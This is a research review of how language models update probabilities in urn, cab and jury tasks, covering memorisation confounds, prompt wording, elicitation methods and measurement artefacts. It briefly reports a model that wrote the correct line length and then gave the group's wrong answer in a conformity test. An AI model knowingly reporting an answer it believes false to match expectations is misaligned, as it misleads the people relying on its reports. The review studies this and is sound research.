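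The answer format could well explain GPT-4's results, but nobody has shown that it does. In CogBench, GPT-4 had to complete a number straight after "0.", with no room for calculation. In the cage experiment, it could write out Bayes' rule. A model that writes out the formula and inserts the right numbers gives both inputs a weight of 1, so any remaining bias must come from mistakes. CogBench also tested step-by-step prompts, but it reports a gain in accuracy without the two weights. Mu and colleagues' footnote on answers without reasoning doesn't give the weights either.

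The tasks also differ in how much calculation the evidence requires. CogBench uses a single ball, so the two likelihoods are the shares of that colour in the two urns, and the prompt states them as plainly as it states the prior. Six draws from a cage require raising fractions to powers. GPT-3.5's printed answers often begin with that calculation and end when it is finished, so the model's neglect of the prior may be partly due to the calculation's length. Giving the same model one-ball and six-ball problems with the same prior would test this.

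People's tendency to favour the sample or the prior also differed between experiments. In the reanalysis by Mu and colleagues, about half of the California students favoured the sample, while just over half of Holt and Smith's laboratory subjects favoured the prior. The two experiments used different people, but the contrast suggests that a tendency found in one task may not carry over to another.

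Other differences probably matter less. CogBench divides a model's weights by the human averages, which can make a model that weights the prior and the evidence equally appear to favour the prior, but hardly by enough to produce the large gap it reports. The two studies also used different temperatures, but the extra randomness of a higher temperature would make both weights harder to estimate without favouring either. OpenAI updated GPT-4 over time, so the two teams may have tested slightly different versions.

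### When the task becomes arithmetic

The models in these experiments are now generations old. In 2025, Mu and colleagues had already found an efficiency close to 100% in a limited check of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. This is because the prompt supplies the prior, the contents of both cages and the sample, so a solver only has to raise two fractions to powers, multiply each by its prior and compare the results. Current models do this arithmetic without error when they can write out their steps. The test then can't distinguish between them, because they all have c = d = 1 and no noise.

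The ceiling depends on that condition. In 2026, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, reran CogBench on Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025 that can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning. They also tried a method of their own, in which the model repeatedly chooses from a set of specialised prompts, such as one for breaking a problem into parts and one for checking a proposed answer, and then combines the results. The scores for the wheel-and-urn problem are on CogBench's scale of accuracy, where 0 is random answering and 1 is the average person:

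| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| Majority vote over many direct answers | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Repeated requests to reconsider | 0.72 | −0.80 |
| Specialised prompts | 1.57 | 1.60 |

The number in each name is the number of parameters in billions. When the models answered directly, the smaller one did much worse than people and the larger one only matched them. With the specialised prompts, both did much better than people, and their scores were so close that they may have been near the top of the scale. Javadov and colleagues report that this method did at least as well on the problem as Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode. The other two rows used the same number of model calls as the specialised prompts, 11 per answer for the small model and 17 for the large one, so extra computation alone did not produce the gain. Asking the larger model to reconsider repeatedly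 left it worse than random. Each figure comes from a single set of deterministic runs or a similarly small sample, so the exact values matter less than the gap between direct answers and worked ones. The scores measure accuracy, not which input a model favoured when it answered directly.

A perfect score on Grether's cages still shows that a model can extract the relevant numbers from a page of instructions, recognise that the prior matters, choose the right formula and apply it without mistakes. GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the prior matters, and GPT-4 made mistakes in applying the formula. A model that can't solve a problem with every number supplied is unlikely to do better when some are missing.

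But the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods, which outside the experiment usually have to be estimated. Someone who reads a news report has to notice that it bears on an existing belief, recall how strong that belief was, and judge how much more likely the report would be if the belief were true than if it were false. A model that updates correctly with bingo cages could still treat a weak rumour as strong evidence because it misjudged the likelihood ratio. Progress on problems with a calculable answer also does not imply that models are becoming more like the rational agent of economics in general. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran a large set of experiments on human biases across several families of models and found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like responses in tasks about preferences.

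*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) keeps the urns but withholds one of the numbers. It gives a model the prior and a chip from one of two urns, and tells it to use Bayes' rule. A simulated reporter then draws another chip and announces its colour. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't say so. Suppose the urns are equally likely and split 70 to 30, and the model's own chip and the reported one are both red. The probability of the mostly red urn is 70% if the report is uninformative, 79% if the reporter is right 80% of the time, and 84% if the reporter is always right. The arithmetic is as easy as before, but the answer now depends on the accuracy the model assigns to the reporter, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply.

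## When the model knows the experiment

Descriptions of Edwards's urns, Grether's cages and the cab problem have been in print for decades, along with the correct answers and the mistakes people make, so a language model's training data very likely includes them. The model's answers may come from memory instead of the evidence in the prompt, and the effect on c and d depends on what it memorized.

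### What a model may have learned

A model may have learned the answer to a famous problem. Given eight red and four blue chips from Edwards's urns, such a model answers 97%, so its evidence weight c comes out at 1 even though it hasn't weighed the evidence. Its prior weight d can't be estimated from this problem, because the urns are equally likely. If the model keeps answering 97% when the urns and priors change, a Grether regression over many problems will show both weights as zero and a constant of about 3.4, the log-odds of 97%.

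A model may also have learned Bayes' rule, which solves every problem of this kind. In that case, c and d are both 1 whatever numbers the problem uses, apart from arithmetic errors.

A model may instead have learned the human error. If it repeats the usual human answer of 70% or 80% on the original problem, its c is 0.25 to 0.41. A model that has learned the broader lesson, that people update too little and neglect base rates, could show weights below 1 even on urns that nobody has described before. Those weights would look human, but they would come from text about human errors rather than from difficulty judging the evidence.

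A model may have memorized both the correct answer and the error, which push c in opposite directions. If it gives the correct 97% half the time and the erroneous 75% the other half, its average c is 0.66, though neither answer has a c close to that. Researchers can catch this by plotting the individual answers before averaging them.

Whether knowing the formula is a confound depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a model can calculate a posterior from stated numbers, knowing the formula is part of the ability being tested. The model must still put the right numbers into the formula, which also works for urns that appear in no textbook. Similarly, a doctor can legitimately use Bayes' rule, learned in medical school, to interpret a test result.

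A model's knowledge of Bayes' rule does confound two broader claims. The first is that models are better Bayesians than people. That comparison might look very different if experimenters had given their human subjects the formula and a calculator. The second is that a model will weigh evidence well outside such problems, where nothing indicates that Bayes' rule applies. Changing the numbers in the problem doesn't help test either claim, because the model can use the same formula. For comparisons between models, experimenters can give all of them the formula. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* does this, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the differences between the answers it reports.

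### Naming the experiment

No published study has separated these kinds of knowledge for urns, but several 2026 studies did something similar for other experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran five classic psychology experiments on language models in four versions each. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook material or an invented equivalent. In Asch's conformity experiment, for example, several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. The invented equivalent replaced the lines with strings of symbols.

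The following results are for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the only one that Bose tested on all five experiments:

| Effect (0 = none) | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of wrong answers that follow the group | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Framing: extra preference for the safe option when the prompt describes gains, not losses | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
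| Anchoring: pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue a failing project after spending money on it | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fifth experiment, the model had to divide points between two arbitrary groups. It refused in 10% to 24% of trials, depending on the version, so its other answers are hard to compare.

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity trials, gpt-oss-120B often wrote down the correct length and then gave the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. An urn experiment could go wrong in the same way if a model calculated 97% but reported 75% because participants in such studies usually give that answer.

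The framing effect was larger on the invented scenario than on the textbook one. If the model had merely recalled the published percentages, the effect should have been larger on the textbook scenario. Bose suggests that the model may have learned a general script, in which gains and losses produce different choices, and applied it more freely where it had no specific answer to recall. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one scenario of each kind.

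Meta's Llama 3.3 70B behaved more as simple recall would predict. It almost never conformed, even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also described the model as warm and cooperative, it conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook lines but only 4% with the invented symbol strings. With the same description, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% and 86% of trials, respectively. The Llama models sometimes misread the symbol strings even without a group to follow, so the two tasks were not equally hard for them.

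The sunk-cost results limit how far these findings apply, since they show that a model can have read about a bias without displaying it. The sunk-cost effect is as famous as the others, but naming it made no difference.

The anchoring results show that inventing content can change the information available to a model. The model ignored the arbitrary number when it knew the true quantity, and copied it when the quantity was fictional. In the fictional case it had no other information, so relying on the number may have been sensible. Urn problems avoid this difficulty as long as the prompt supplies the prior, the proportions and the sample in every version.

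Bose did not test a wrong label, and concedes that the results could therefore be explained another way. The phrase "conformity experiment" hints at how to behave, so a model could follow it without recognising the experiment. An urn study could distinguish these explanations by using labels that predict different errors. A model that follows the label should show a lower d when the prompt calls the task a study of base-rate neglect, and a lower c instead when it calls the same task a study of conservatism. A model that recognises the task itself should give the same answers under both labels.

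### Rewording it

A gentler test keeps the experiment and changes only its wording. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 published experiments and ran them on ten models. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether the model's data supported the same conclusions as the human data.

For two of the experiments, they also rewrote the materials. A paraphrased version changed the wording but kept every name, number and answer option, and an anonymised version replaced the names of people, places and institutions with generic descriptions. One experiment was Joshua Knobe's 2003 study of side effects, in which 82% of people said that a company chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% said that he had intentionally helped it. The other was the trust game, in which one player sends part of $10 to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient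 decides how much to return.

Rewriting the studies barely changed the scores. Across four models and 72 runs, the average score on Knobe's study fell from 0.968 to 0.924 with paraphrasing and to 0.916 with anonymisation. On the trust game, it fell from 0.352 to 0.321 and 0.345, respectively.

Liu and colleagues then used a recognition probe. After showing a model the materials, they asked whether it could name the authors or the type of experiment.

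| Model | Knobe's study: recognised | Score | Trust game: recognised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

Recognizing the experiment wasn't necessary to reproduce the human result, since gpt-oss-120B matched people on Knobe's study but almost never identified it. Recognition wasn't sufficient either, because both models usually identified the trust game and still didn't play it as people did.

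These controls would be weak for urn problems. An anonymised version of Edwards's problem would still contain the numbers 70%, 30%, eight and four, which are enough for a model to recite 97%. A failed probe shows only that the model couldn't name the source. It may still have learned the pattern of answers from texts that never mention the source.

Liu and colleagues also argue that memory should raise a model's scores, so the low average of 0.397 is evidence against memorisation. This argument doesn't apply to urn problems, because their score rewards similarity to people, and a model that remembers the correct answer to an urn problem will answer less like people do. Their 12 experiments include Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 work on representativeness and sample size, which is close to the urn literature, but Liu and colleagues did not rewrite its materials.

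### Changing what pays

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, went further and changed the experiments so that the well-known result no longer earned the most points. Groups of agents, each run by one of twelve small open models, played five games from economics and social science, each in its original form and three variants. The first variant had a new story and new labels but the same payoffs, the second also changed the numbers, and the third changed the payoffs so that copying people would lose points. In a separate session, Bin Tareaf asked the models whether they recognised the game, and their answers did not predict any of their behaviour.

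The ultimatum game shows why the last variant is useful. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people tend to turn down offers below about a third. In the altered game, a responder who rejects receives 40 points, so one who follows the payoffs should reject any offer below 40. A responder who copies the human pattern should reject only offers below about 33.

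These two rules give different answers only for offers between roughly 30 and 40. In the original design, the same model made the offers and answered them, and seven of nine models never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points.

A version of DeepSeek's R1, the only one of the twelve models trained in reasoning, was also the only one to put its threshold in the right place. It rejected offers of 37 points or less over 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the human one and it earned fewer points than it could have. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Total rejection rates would have hidden these differences. All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card,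 and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so we can't infer much about the best current systems from these results.

In another of the games, the order of a list made models look as though they were reproducing an experiment they had read about. Twenty-four agents had to agree on a name from a list of ten, which every agent saw in the same order. In several models they agreed almost at once, always on the first name. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, five of these models needed between 75 and 129 interactions to reach agreement, up from 50, though they still settled on a shared favourite name. If an urn study always lists the mostly red urn first, researchers could likewise mistake an order effect for memory.

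### Urns without a famous answer

The simplest way to apply these methods to urns is to change the proportions. Suppose one urn's chips are 58% red and 42% blue, and the other urn has the reverse. A red chip now has a likelihood ratio of 58/42, or 1.38. Eight red and four blue chips still leave a surplus of four red chips, so the odds are 1.38⁴, or 3.64, and the correct probability is 78%. A model that recites 97% is off by 19 points. An experimenter who looked only at this problem would calculate a c of 2.6 and might report strong overinference.

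But 78% is also close to the usual human answer to the original problem. A model that recites 75% would have a c of 0.85 with the new urns and look almost Bayesian. The altered problems therefore need correct answers that are far from both 97% and the range from 70% to 80%. The table gives two such problems. In one, a ten-sided die determines the urn, and only one face selects the mostly red urn. In the other, an assistant records every red chip as blue and every blue chip as red, so a record of eight red and four blue means that four red and eight blue were drawn.

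| Problem, with eight red and four blue chips on record | Bayes' rule | Recited correct answer | Recited human answer | Human-like rule, with c and d at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 urns, equal priors | 97% | 97% | 70–80% | 80% |
| 58/42 urns, equal priors | 78% | 97% | 70–80% | 63% |
| 58/42 urns, prior of 1/10 | 29% | 97% | 70–80% | 41% |
| 58/42 urns, equal priors, colours swapped in the record | 22% | 97% | 70–80% | 37% |

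The first row can't show whether a model is reciting a human answer or applying a human-like rule, but the others can. The last row is the closest equivalent to Bin Tareaf's altered payoffs. A model that recognises an urn problem and applies the usual formula without reading the description of the assistant will answer 78% when the correct answer is 22%.

The proportions can be even more unusual. Suppose that four sevenths of the balls in urn A and two sevenths of those in urn B are striped, and that seven draws with replacement produce four striped balls and three plain ones. The sample matches urn A exactly. The likelihood ratio for A over B is 2⁴ × (3/5)³, or 3.46, so urn A has a probability of 78% if the urns are equally likely. With a prior of 1/8 for urn A, the correct answer is 33%. Anyone who judges by resemblance will choose A, although Bayes' rule favours B. Grether's cages contain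 cases like this, but the correct answer in those is 41% or 58%, so a small error can flip the choice. In this example, ignoring the prior raises the answer by 45 points.

A new cover story is the weakest of these changes if the numbers stay the same. It can also cause problems, because people's answers shift when the urn problem is retold as a story about a theft or a taxi accident. The story has to make clear that the source was chosen at random and that each draw was independent, or a different answer may be reasonable.

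Recent human experiments also provide unfamiliar designs. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants see two carts, each with an urn X and an urn Y that hold 20 purple and orange balls. The carts represent competing accounts of what the urns contain, and a die determines which urn is in use. A model whose training ended before September 2026 can't have read about this experiment, though later models may have.

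### Biases on request

Even a bias that survives new numbers may not be the model's own, because models can adopt a bias when a prompt asks for one. The model jurors in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* heard evidence from criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. Some prompts told them to follow Bayes' rule, and others told them to follow Grether's rule with a prior weight of 1 and an evidence weight of 2. The table shows how often four of the six models convicted after the first round of evidence:

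| Model | Weak evidence first: Bayes | Weak evidence first: c = 2 | Strong evidence first: Bayes | Strong evidence first: c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22% | 40% | 87% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 58% | 87% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 41% | 56% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 54% | 47% | 74% |

Convictions rose in every case, though barely for GPT-5 when the strong evidence came first. These increases don't establish that the models applied the equation. The study generally set the prior probability of guilt at 50%, so an evidence weight of 2 squares the odds of guilt, which can't move them from one side of even to the other. As with Grether's cages, a juror who convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not would reach the same verdicts under both rules. The models may have used a threshold above 50%, in which case stronger beliefs would produce more convictions. They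 may also have taken the instruction to mean that they should favour the prosecution in general.

The same study estimated Grether's weights for real judges from their verdicts and put those weights into the prompts. In ten sampled court sessions, five of the seven models then matched the actual verdicts 5 to 9 percentage points more often than when given a verbal description of the judge's character. The other two, both Llama models, did slightly worse with the weights than with the description. Training worked as well as prompting. After practice with various updating rules, three small models came 17% to 36% closer to the beliefs that the rules required, even with weights outside the range they had practised on.

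An estimate of c or d therefore describes a model together with its instructions. A c of 0.4 could be the model's default behavior or a response to a prompt that casts it as a participant in an experiment. Liu and colleagues found that changing the description of the participant moved scores by more than 32 percentage points, while paraphrasing the prompt moved them by at most 8.8. Many urn studies closely copy the instructions given to human subjects, including the promise of payment, and those instructions may suggest that the model should answer as a human subject would.

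People may not share the resulting bias. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared how people changed their opinions with how models did when simulating the same people from the same starting opinions. Wording a statement for or against its topic had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds. On one topic, Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by 0.50 under one wording and 0.13 under the other, while people shifted by 0.43 and 0.36.

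Before attributing a bias to the model itself, a researcher would want to see it with new numbers, with misleading labels, and under a neutral prompt that mentions no experiment or participant. The bias should also persist when the prompt asks for the correct probability. If c rises to 1 under that prompt, the model could already calculate the answer, and the earlier low value came from how it interpreted the task.

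### The missing audit

No published urn study appears to have run the full set of controls: new proportions and priors, a new story, cases where resemblance and Bayes' rule disagree, a changed rule, right and wrong labels, and a recognition probe, with c and d estimated separately in each condition. Mu and colleagues come fairly close, since they used two cage designs and replaced the urns with ponds of fish. CogBench varies the wheel and the urns, which would expose a model that recites a single number. But both take their designs from published experiments, and neither can distinguish a biased model from one that is imitating people. Bini and colleagues include a question that psychologists designed in 1990 about sample size and two urns of beads, so a model could answer it from memory.

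Current guidelines don't require these controls. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on models, ran their own, and recommended seven practices, such as keeping the default temperature and reporting invalid answers. None of the seven involves altered versions or a recognition probe. The researchers do recommend open-ended answers, because multiple-choice options may prompt a model to recall training text or let it guess the purpose of the study. Their advice to include examples in complex tasks needs care in urn experiments, because a worked example would teach the model the formula.

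The audit would be most informative for models that must answer immediately, because memory and habit then influence the answer more. A current model that can calculate before answering will probably get every row of the urn table right. That would rule out recitation, but it wouldn't show how the model weighs evidence without the formula.

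## Asking a model for a probability: how the question changes the answer

New urn proportions can stop a model from reciting a memorized answer, but the researcher still has to elicit its belief. There are at least six ways to do this, and they can give different values of c for the same model and urns.

| Method | What the researcher records in Edwards's problem | What it assumes | How it fails |
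|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The urn that the model names | The model names the urn it treats as more probable | Beliefs of 51% and 99% give the same choice |
| Stated probability | A written number, such as 95% | The number matches whatever drives the model's other answers | Models round, and their numbers shift with the wording |
| Token probability | The probability of "red" against "blue" as the next word | The probability of a word equals the probability of a fact | It also depends on phrasing and on any text the model has just written |
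| Repeated sampling | The share of many replies that name the mostly red urn | Variation between replies matches uncertainty | A model that always names the likelier urn scores 100% |
| Weighted candidates | Five probabilities, each with a weight, and their weighted average | The weights mean something | Averaging can blur the effect of the evidence |
| Bet | A stake, or a report under a payment rule | The model pursues the prize and follows the rule | There is no prize, and the rule is one more thing to misread |

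A researcher can narrow down a model's belief by asking for several choices instead of one, telling it to pick the red urn only if that urn's probability is above 10%, then 20%, and so on, and seeing where the choices switch. But if the thresholds stop at 90%, the choices of a model that solves Edwards's problem correctly show only that its c is above 0.65.

Repeated sampling is also unreliable at the same end of the scale. Even if a model answers "red" exactly 96.7% of the time, which is the correct probability to one decimal place, a set of twenty replies has about a 50% chance of being all "red", which gives an estimate of 100%.

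Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to write particular words, which can differ from how likely it considers an event, even though they seem like the most direct measure. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out that multiplying token probabilities penalises longer phrases, so a wordy description of one urn would lower its score whatever the evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in a model's reply. That average measures the model's certainty about its wording, so a firm "No" can score as high as a firm "Yes". *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which GPT-4.1 mini was asked for five probabilities and appears to have drafted the numbers in prose, then copied them into its final list, in 76% of replies. The copied numbers had token probabilities close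 to 100%, however uncertain the model was about the event.

Researchers disagree about whether stated or token probabilities are better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found a persistent gap between the two, with stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which kind does better can depend on the measure used to compare them, even for the same answers. Those studies concern a model's confidence that its answer is right. For updating, Farmer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern with both kinds of probability, but the size of their exponent depended on how they obtained the probabilities. A weight estimated from stated probabilities may therefore differ from one estimated from the same model's token probabilities.

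### How well a stated number predicts what a model does

One way to judge a stated probability is to see whether it predicts the model's other answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about each uncertain fact in 16 ways, requesting a number, a rating, a range or a decision. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, with facts such as whether a patient had chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which all 16 answers depend on a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the belief.

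For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary. This is good evidence for asking a strong model for a number, but the score measures only whether the cases are ranked correctly. A model that always reported half the correct log-odds would rank them perfectly and still have a c of 0.5.

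A second test, by Smolin and Wilder, does check the scale. They posed equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, or a bet. For example, acting whenever the probability exceeds 10% is the best policy if the penalty for a missed case is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, or if a bet wins nine points when the event occurs and loses one when it doesn't. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they use as examples, came closest to switching at the intended threshold in every version. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

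Even strong models' stated probabilities leave out information that their other answers contain. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models patient records and asked in separate conversations for the probability of a disease and for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contained everything the model had extracted from the record, the diagnosis would add no information about who was ill, but it did for every model and dataset. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models extract more information than they report. Noise could produce the same result, because two noisy readings of one belief are more informative than either alone.

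### Bets without money

Economists pay people for honest reports, for instance through the BDM lottery that Holt and Smith used. The mathematics behind these schemes assumes that the person wants the money. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) explains that a strictly proper scoring rule, which pays according to the report and the outcome, gives a risk-neutral agent a reason to report its true belief. A model in an experiment receives no payment, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that once a model is in use, an honest or dishonest answer doesn't directly lead to reward or punishment. Yamin and colleagues add that it is hard to justify assuming that a model has any particular preferences, or to make a simulated incentive credible.

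The proof that honest answers earn the most on average therefore doesn't apply to models. The text about payment may still affect their answers, as any other wording might. When Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would determine their score, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the same prompt, but Llama 4 Scout's changed considerably more.

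Fictional money can still draw out information that a yes-or-no question misses. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they also staked between 1 and 100,000 invented coins on each prediction, at even odds, from an opening balance of a million. Accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The size of the stake was more revealing:

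| Stake in coins | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

At even odds, though, a bettor who wants the highest expected balance should put the maximum on the surest predictions until the coins run out. Stakes therefore give at best a ranking of predictions by confidence, not a probability for each. Part of the pattern may also come from timing, since both balances and accuracy rose over the four rounds. The comparison group gave only yes-or-no predictions, so the experiment didn't test whether a stake is more informative than a plain percentage.

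Payment has a literal counterpart only in training, where a reward changes the model's parameters. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewarded models with 1 minus the squared distance between the stated and the correct probability. The models' stated beliefs improved, but their decisions did not necessarily improve. Rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions without a matching improvement in stated beliefs. A reward can therefore make a model's stated probability more accurate without making the model act on it. In an ordinary urn experiment, where nothing is at stake, asking directly for the probability is simpler and leaves less to misunderstand.

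### Noise and incoherence

Stated probabilities can also contradict one another. In Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, the subjects were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, which had to answer with a number and nothing else. The questions covered 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For any two events A and B,

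P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers typically gave a total above zero, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement in which every answer shifts part of the way towards 50%. Suppose the three probabilities are 30%, 20% and 50%, so adding the first two and subtracting the third gives zero. If each answer moves a fifth of the way to 50%, the answers become 34%, 26% and 50%, and the total rises to 10 percentage points. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

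The same shift would distort an urn experiment. A model that calculates 96.7% in Edwards's problem and then moves a fifth of the way to 50% reports 87%, which gives a c of 0.57. A researcher would record underinference, although the only error is in the reporting. Tests with balanced urns and samples can't reveal the shift, because the correct answer is already 50%.

The problem persists in newer models. Yamin and colleagues tested whether GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout follow a similar rule: a patient's probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for, say, active and inactive people, weighted by how likely the patient is to be active. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on real frequencies did, and none was consistently best. Models whose probabilities agreed well with their decisions did not necessarily follow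 this rule closely.

Answers also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. Zhu and Griffiths found the most variation in answers near 50% and the least near 0 and 100%, another pattern that people share. In Jhang's experiments, two answers to the same prompt differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. With the two smaller models, comparing one answer before the evidence with one after it could easily show an apparent ten-point update that is only noise.

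### Answering at once or calculating first

A small change in wording can determine whether a model calculates. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, adapted the engineers-and-lawyers problem. They described a professor from a group of 100, of whom either 75 or 25 taught computer science and the rest humanities. Going from 25 computer scientists to 75 should multiply the odds by nine. With an uninformative description, GPT-4o correctly answered 75% and 25%. With a description that fitted a computer scientist, it answered 78% and 74%, which corresponds to a prior weight d of only 0.10. When Li and Rui changed "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability", the models worked through Bayes' rule step by step and the bias reversed.

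A model may use different numbers in such a calculation than it gives when asked for them separately. In another of Li and Rui's tests, GPT-4o had to supply the prior itself, which was the share of graduate students in one field. It estimated 2% to 4% when asked separately, but used 10% to 30% when calculating the posterior.

In 2026, reasoning still made a large difference on problems with a calculable answer. Sun and colleagues showed models a table of past cases, from which they could work out the probability of an outcome, and asked separately for that probability and for nine decisions with different costs. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly errors. Without reasoning, it often made decisions that didn't fit its own stated probabilities. This was partly a failure to act on a known probability, since even when the prompt supplied the probability, it chose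 the action that followed only 87% to 90% of the time. An experimenter who inferred its beliefs from its choices would have mistaken these decision errors for errors in its probability estimates.

Reasoning also makes the answers vary more. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. Repeating the question after the same reasoning therefore understates the noise, and a prior and posterior from separate conversations may differ partly because the model reasoned differently in each.

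### Near certainty, a point or two can change the verdict

A Grether regression magnifies small differences near 0 and 100%. The correct answer to Edwards's problem has log-odds of 3.39, and dividing the log-odds of an answer by 3.39 gives c:

| Answer | Log-odds | Evidence weight c | Distance from 96.7%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.65 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 97% | 3.48 | 1.03 | 0.3 |
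| 99% | 4.60 | 1.36 | 2.3 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 3.3 |

A model that calculates the right answer and rounds it to the nearest five points will write 95% and appear to underinfer. Such rounding is common. Jhang cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which most confidence ratings were multiples of five, usually between 80% and 100%. A rounded answer of 95% is compatible with any c from 0.74 to 1.08. The range is much narrower for an answer of 70%, from 0.22 to 0.29.

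Noise in the model's answers adds to the problem, because errors that cancel out when probabilities are averaged don't cancel out in log-odds. A model that answers 93.5% half the time and 99.9% the other half averages 96.7%, which is correct, but its average c is 1.41 rather than 1.

Answers of 100% force the researcher to do something, since a regression can't use an infinite value. The usual repair is truncation, which replaces 100% with a number just below it. Smolin and Wilder use 99.99% when they fit their model of beliefs, which is a different kind of model, but in a Grether regression the choice of limit can decide the result. Suppose a model answers Edwards's problem ten times, with 95% nine times and 100% once:

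| Treatment of the 100% answer | Average c |
|---|---|
| Drop it | 0.87 |
| Replace it with 99% | 0.92 |
| Replace it with 99.9% | 0.99 |
| Replace it with 99.99% | 1.05 |

The same ten answers show underinference, almost perfect updating or slight overinference. Dropping the case avoids an arbitrary limit but removes the most confident answer, which lowers c. Across many problems, the dropped cases will mostly be those with strong evidence, so the remaining data cover a different set of problems and could make a model that jumps to 100% too readily look cautious.

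Researchers can instead measure the error in percentage points, which keeps every error finite. But, as with CogBench's accuracy score, large errors in the use of evidence then look very small near 0% and 100%. If the correct answer is 99.99%, an answer of 99% is off by less than one point, although it uses only half the evidence. Fitting c and d to the probabilities themselves has a similar effect, because the estimates then depend mostly on problems with answers in the middle of the range.

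It is better to choose problems whose answers don't need truncation. In Edwards's problem, changing the answer by one percentage point changes c by about 0.09. This effect is smallest, at about 0.045, when the correct answer is near 82%, and rises to 0.20 when the correct answer is 55%, because the evidence is then so weak that a small error is proportionally large. Rerunning the analysis with several truncation limits would also show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of limit.

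### Jhang's test of wording and format

Another option is to change the question so that the model gives fewer extreme answers. Jhang tested this on everyday inferences, where a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The experiment used up to 240 items, each with an image caption, a conclusion, one sentence that strengthened the conclusion and one that weakened it.

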